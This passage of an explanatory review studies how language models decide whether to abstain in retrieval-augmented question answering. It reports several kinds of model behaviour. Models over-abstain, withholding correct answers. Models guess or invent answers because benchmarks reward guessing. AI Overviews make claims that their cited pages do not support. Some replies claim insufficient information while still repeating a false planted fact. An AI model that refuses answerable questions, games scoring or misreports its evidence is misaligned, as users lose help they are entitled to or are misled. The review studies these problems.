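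Researchers also disagree about how to score a correct answer that a model gives from memory. GPT-4o answered 61.4% of the MuSiQue questions correctly when the judge found the context insufficient. Joren and colleagues count those answers as correct. TRIAD's rule would count them as failures to abstain, except any that the text supported despite the judge's label, so the same responses could make a model look good or bad. Kirichenko and colleagues avoided part of the problem by leaving Natural Questions out of AbstentionBench after finding that many of its queries were answerable without the passage, and Itai and colleagues avoided it by using invented facts.

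When explicitly told to abstain if the documents lack the answer, several models from 2025 and 2026 answer less than 10% of the time from documents that merely share the question's topic. That figure shouldn't be applied to a product with a looser prompt. The most informative test for someone choosing a model would use their own instruction and the passages their own retriever returns when it fails.

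### Unsupported claims in Google's AI Overviews

Outside researchers can see the answers from a product such as Google's AI Overviews and the pages it cites, but not the instructions or text that the model received. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

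The study split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. They contradicted 4.1%, and their retrievable text did not address 7.0% (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding).

Some of the 7.0% may have had support that the researchers couldn't see. They left out pages on social media sites such as Reddit, Facebook and YouTube, because those sites are hard for a program to read reliably, and they kept only the visible part of paywalled pages. Fewer than 1% of pages had paywalls, so paywalls can't explain much of the 7.0%. The social media sites could explain more, since Facebook and Reddit were the second and fourth most cited sources in a separate test by Oumi.

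Oumi found that about half of the Overviews contained facts that the cited sources didn't support, and The Decoder put the share at 56% among correct answers from the newer model. These shares look far worse than the 11% from Xu and colleagues, but Oumi counted whole answers, while Xu and colleagues counted claims. If each claim independently had an 11% chance of being unsupported, an answer with seven claims would have a 1 − 0.89^7 = 56% chance of containing at least one unsupported claim. The two results are therefore compatible, though the close match is partly luck, because unsupported claims probably cluster in particular answers and the studies used different searches and judges.

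TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports Google's objection that Oumi used an OpenAI benchmark that contains errors. Errors in the benchmark's reference answers would distort the count of accurate Overviews. They would have less effect on the count of Overviews supported by their cited pages, because that check compares each Overview with the pages.

An unsupported claim can still be true. Oumi found that about nine in ten Overviews were accurate, so many of those with unsupported facts must have been accurate. Even a claim that conflicts with its source could be true if the page is out of date. The 11.0% is the share of claims that a user could not confirm by reading the cited pages, and the share of false claims could be higher or lower.

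The audit also doesn't show how often an irrelevant passage led to an unsupported claim. Such a claim could also have come from the model's memory, from an uncited page or from a misreading of a page that did contain the answer. The ordinary search results aren't enough to identify the source either, because 29.8% of the websites that the Overviews cited were not on the first page of results for the same search.

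Xu and colleagues also found that support for claims was largely unrelated to the credibility of the sources, so choosing more reputable websites would probably not fix the problem. But a page on a reputable website may still not answer the question. To find out whether such irrelevant pages caused the unsupported claims, researchers would need the text that Google's model received for each search, and ideally a way to rerun the search without that text.

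## Ways to make a model abstain, and what they cost

Developers can make a model abstain more often by changing how they score, prompt or train it, or how they filter its answers. Each method can also make the model withhold correct answers, so a drop in unsupported answers is hard to judge without a count of the correct answers lost.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, takes away c points for a wrong one and gives 0 for abstaining. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

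p − c(1 − p) = p(1 + c) − c

Answering beats abstaining when this is above 0, which means that p must be greater than c/(1 + c).

Suppose a test has 100 questions and the retriever finds the answer to 60 of them. A cautious model and a guessing model both get those 60 right. On the other 40, the cautious model always abstains, while the guessing model always answers and happens to be right 4 times.

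| Penalty for a wrong answer (c) | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above | Cautious model's score | Guessing model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −44 |

With c = 0, the score is plain accuracy, and the guessing model wins even though it gave users 36 wrong answers.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models still invent answers partly because developers tune them to do well on tests that reward guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may rate "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains invented details. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive, because a model still gains by guessing whenever the search fails. The paper shows that guessing raises scores but doesn't measure how much of the guessing in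 current models comes from this kind of scoring.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and warning it that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the formula above, rearranged. For a threshold of 75%, their formula gives a penalty of 3, though the paper prints 2.

Stating the penalty for wrong answers makes comparisons between models fairer. When the penalty is hidden, a low one favors models that answer more often and a high one favors models that abstain more often, so the ranking depends on a value the models were not given. A model that can judge its own confidence can adjust to a stated penalty, and testers can check whether it does by repeating the same questions with different thresholds. Kalai and colleagues want stated penalties added to established benchmarks because specialized hallucination tests get less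 attention. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version they published in *Nature*, calls tests with stated penalties "open rubric" evaluations.

Some newer benchmarks do penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests factual knowledge without passages, and its main score sets c at 1. A model that abstained on every question would score 0. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) released the benchmark, it reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0.

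Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* page now lists Gemini 4 Argon as having the lowest "hallucination rate," at 4%. This means the model gave a wrong answer to 4% of the questions it failed to answer correctly and abstained on the rest of those. Because the test supplies no passages, the figure doesn't show how the model would respond to a distracting one.

### Telling a model to abstain

The cheapest method is to add a sentence to the prompt. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested how well this works for three small models: Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The benchmark, GRAB-RAG, uses 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 from HotpotQA. It pairs each question with up to four sets of five passages:

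- Supportive: only gold passages, repeated to fill the five places.
- Degraded: gold passages in three places and related passages without the answer in the other two.
- Missing: five related passages without the answer.
- Misleading: one gold passage edited to support a wrong answer, and four related passages without the answer.

For the misleading set, a program replaced the answer with something of the same type. In a passage about Ram Nath Kovind taking office as president of India in July 2017, it replaced his name with Jaime Jarrín. The program could make a suitable edit for only 532 of the 1,000 questions. Setiawan read 200 of the edited passages and judged 13% to be broken, including one about a conflict between Indonesia and the Samuel Adams Brewery. Leaving out the broken ones didn't change the main result.

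Setiawan compared five policies. The basic prompt told the model to answer using only the passages. Another version added that it should abstain if they didn't contain enough information, and a third also asked it to reason about this step by step. The last two policies used the version with the added sentence, then checked the answer against the model's memory:

1. The model answers from the passages. If it abstains, the process ends there.
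2. The model answers the same question without passages and rates its confidence from 0 to 100. If it abstains or gives a rating below 50, the answer from the passages stands.
3. Otherwise, the "matching" check abstains unless the two answers have nearly the same wording. The "contradiction" check asks a separate entailment model whether any passage contradicts the remembered answer, and abstains if one does.

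The table averages results over the three models and two datasets. "Lost" is the share of questions the model abstained on, out of those it had answered correctly from supportive passages when told to abstain if necessary.

| Policy | Answered, missing | Answered, misleading | Answered, supportive | Lost, supportive | Lost, degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 6% | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
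| Told to abstain | 0.3% | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% | 8.7% |
| Told to reason first | 0% | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Matching check | 0.1% | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
| Contradiction check | 0.2% | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

On the 532 questions whose answer was missing and that also have a misleading version, no model answered more than 1% when told to abstain if necessary. Even the basic prompt worked well here, probably because it still presented abstaining as an option. Every prompt required a reply in a fixed format with a field for "answer" or "abstain."

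The 41.6% for misleading passages combines results that range from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. When models were told to abstain if necessary, 63% of the answers they gave repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct.

Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure, because the benchmark tests whether models can detect unreliable evidence. But a model that repeats the planted error has followed its instructions, by the standard that applied to the passage with the wrong date for Lincoln. The edited passage has enough information to answer the question, and none of the other four passages gives a different answer. Setiawan also concludes that the instruction makes models check whether the evidence is sufficient, not whether it is correct.

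Models abstained on 81.7% of the misleading HotpotQA questions, compared with 52.4% of those from Natural Questions. Setiawan suggests that an edit in HotpotQA often breaks the chain of facts a question depends on, which makes the edit easier to notice. A missing passage may be a simpler explanation. Each HotpotQA question has two gold passages, but the misleading set includes only the edited one, so many of these questions may have been unanswerable, and the models may have abstained without detecting the edit.

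### What the extra caution costs

The simple instruction also lost correct answers, although the table shows none lost with supportive passages. The table shows zero because the questions the model got right under this instruction are the baseline. Compared with the basic prompt, the instruction turned 378 answers into abstentions in 3,000 tests with supportive passages. Of those answers, 173 had been correct, or about 6 per 100 questions. The other 205 didn't exactly match a recorded answer, but most shared some words with one, so a few may also have been right.

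The memory checks discarded far more correct answers. With supportive passages, the matching check discarded half of the answers the model had been getting right, and the contradiction check discarded 31%, mainly because the models' memories were poor. Without passages, the models answered only 12% of the 532 questions correctly, yet when they gave an answer, their average confidence was 91 out of 100. When a correct passage conflicts with a confident but wrong memory, these checks make the system abstain. Developers add retrieval partly to correct wrong memories, so the checks remove much of its benefit.

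Setiawan tested this explanation for Llama on Natural Questions by giving the contradiction check the correct answer instead of the remembered one. The share of correct answers lost fell from 30.5% to 1.1% with supportive passages, but only from 63.9% to 58.3% with degraded ones, so a better memory wouldn't solve the whole problem. The entailment model may be labeling some related passages as contradictions when they are just about something else.

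The memory checks can also miss a planted error if the model gives the same wrong answer without passages. They barely affected Phi on HotpotQA because Phi, when given no passages, abstained on 95% of the questions, leaving few answers to compare. Setiawan presents both checks as ways to diagnose the problem and does not recommend using them in a product.

All of these results come from models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, compressed to run on a home graphics card. A larger model would remember more facts, which should make the memory checks less wasteful. But it might still follow a false passage. Setiawan cites earlier research in which leading models of the time readily accepted false evidence if it was coherent and convincing.

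### Setting a threshold outside the model

Another approach leaves the model alone and decides afterwards which of its answers to show. Joren and colleagues call this selective generation. The obvious rule would be to show an answer only if the retrieved text is sufficient, meaning that it supports some plausible answer. But the models they tested were often right without sufficient text, and this rule would discard all of those answers. They therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence:

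1. A separate 24-billion-parameter model, FLAMe, labels the retrieved text as sufficient or insufficient.
2. The answering model estimates the probability that its answer is correct. For proprietary models, the prompt asks for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. For open models, the researchers sample 20 answers and ask the model 5 times whether the answer is correct.
3. A logistic regression, a simple formula fitted to examples whose outcome is known, combines the label and the confidence into one score.
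4. The system shows the answer if the score is above a chosen threshold and abstains otherwise.

Suppose the formula, with made-up weights, starts at −2, adds 3 times the confidence, and adds 1 if the text is sufficient. Logistic regression converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. An answer with a confidence of 0.8 totals 1.4 if the text is sufficient, which converts to 0.80, and 0.4 if it isn't, which converts to 0.60. At a threshold of 0.7, the system would show this answer only if the text was sufficient. But an answer with a confidence of 1.0 would get 0.73 even with insufficient text, so the system would show it.

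Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, and usually raises accuracy on those questions. A medical service might choose a higher threshold than a brainstorming tool. Joren and colleagues report that, compared with a threshold on confidence alone, their method raised accuracy among answered questions by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

The gain from adding the sufficiency label depended on the model, the dataset and the threshold. On HotpotQA, it exceeded 10% for Gemma 2 27B when the system answered only the questions it was most confident about, and 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when the system answered about 70% of the questions. Gemma gained nothing on MuSiQue because the label had a weight of zero in the fitted formula. Gemma answered only 18.4% of the MuSiQue questions correctly, so its low confidence may already have flagged most of the errors.

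The method also needs a second model and extra queries to the first for every question. Because it counts a true answer from memory as correct, it suits a system that is allowed to use both memory and passages. In a system that must answer only from the passages, a label of "insufficient" should be enough to block an answer, however confident the model is.

### Training a model to say "I don't know"

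Joren and colleagues also tried to teach abstention by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions with retrieved text. In some versions of the training data, they replaced 400 of the answers with "I don't know." They chose these 400 either at random or from the examples with insufficient text.

| Training answers | MuSiQue: correct | MuSiQue: abstained | MuSiQue: wrong | HotpotQA: correct | HotpotQA: abstained | HotpotQA: wrong |
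|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% | 46.6% | 9.2% | 44.2% |
| Original answers only | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% | 43.4% | 0% | 56.6% |
| "I don't know" for 400 random examples | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% | 41.6% | 0.8% | 57.6% |
| "I don't know" for 400 with insufficient text | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% | 41.2% | 2.0% | 56.8% |

The versions trained to say "I don't know" abstained less than the model did before fine-tuning, and they gave fewer correct answers and more wrong ones. According to the paper's introduction, fine-tuning can increase abstention but reduce correct answers. That is true only in comparison with the model trained on the original answers, which never abstained.

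The design of the training data may explain this. About 56% of the HotpotQA questions the researchers drew on had insufficient text, or roughly 1,100 of the 2,000 examples. Changing 400 of those answers to "I don't know" left about 700 examples that still trained the model to answer without enough evidence. The researchers also kept whichever saved version of each model gave the most correct answers, which favors models that rarely abstain. Fine-tuning can work better, and adding SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions did make T5 abstain on related passages, but a few hundred "I don't know" examples are not enough.

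### When silence is a loss

The correct answers lost in GRAB-RAG were lost to over-abstention, which means abstaining even though the passage answers the question. Two other studies from 2026 found a different loss, in which unhelpful passages stopped models from correctly answering questions they could have answered correctly without any passages.

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on questions about well-known subjects. When told to use its own knowledge, without any passages, the model was right in 83.7% of 147 runs. When given three true but off-topic passages and told to answer only from them, it abstained in all 147 runs. With passages from an ordinary search, it was right in 77.6% of runs and abstained in 12.2%. For example, it could name the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's team, but it replied "Not enough information" when the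 search missed that fact.

The 147 runs covered only 37 questions and one small model, so the exact rates may not apply to other questions or models. The model fully followed its instructions. For questions this familiar, the system would have been more accurate without retrieval.

Fasolino also found that a model can abstain and still give the user a false claim. In runs with altered passages, 57.6% of the answers that repeated an altered fact also included a statement that there wasn't enough information. A test that counts these replies as abstentions will miss the false claims in them.

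*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) tested newer models on 199 questions about biology papers. The papers were all in the collection, but the system retrieved five abstracts per question, which often lacked the detail needed. With the abstracts, Qwen3.6-35B's abstention rate rose from 22.6% to 74.9%, and its accuracy fell from 33.7% to 12.6%. Qwen3.8-27B's abstention rate rose from 4.0% to 49.8%, and its accuracy fell from 38.7% to 21.1%. The accuracy of a third model, gpt-oss-20b, also fell, but mainly because 162 of its 199 replies ended without a final answer.

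The abstracts lowered accuracy, but they also prevented many wrong answers. The next table converts the reported rates for Qwen3.6 into numbers of questions and scores them with the three penalties from the start of this section. The last row is for an agent, a version of the model that can search repeatedly, read full papers and use the web.

| Qwen3.6 | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score, c = 0 | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 3 |
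|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 67 | 79 | 53 | 67 | −12 | −170 |
| Five abstracts | 25 | 25 | 149 | 25 | 0 | −50 |
| Agent | 173 | 13 | 13 | 173 | 160 | 134 |

With the abstracts, the model gave 42 fewer correct answers and 54 fewer wrong ones. The extra abstentions are therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 0.8 times as much harm as a correct one does good. At c = 3, even the model with abstracts scores below a system that never answers, because half of its answers were wrong.

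Whether silence is right also depends on whether the system may use its memory:

| Do the passages answer the question? | Does the model know the answer? | Must use only the passages | May also use memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes or no | Answer | Answer |
| No | Yes | Abstain | Answer, and say that it comes from memory |
| No | No | Abstain | Abstain |

The two rules differ only when the model could answer correctly from memory but the passages don't contain the answer. A lawyer who asks what a particular manual requires needs an answer from that manual, so a reply from the model's memory would be no use even if it were true. Someone who asks which team Kaepernick played for probably just wants the answer, whatever its source. The model's memory can be wrong, so a system allowed to use it still needs a confidence threshold, set according to the harm a wrong answer would do.

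Searching again can turn some abstentions into supported answers. Qwen3.6, run as an agent, abstained on only 6.5% of the biology questions and made about seven tool calls per question. Fischer and colleagues also checked whether the agent would still abstain when the evidence was missing. With its internet access turned off, it answered 32 of 50 questions correctly. After they removed the source papers from the collection, it abstained on 28 of those 32, answered 3 incorrectly and answered 1 correctly.
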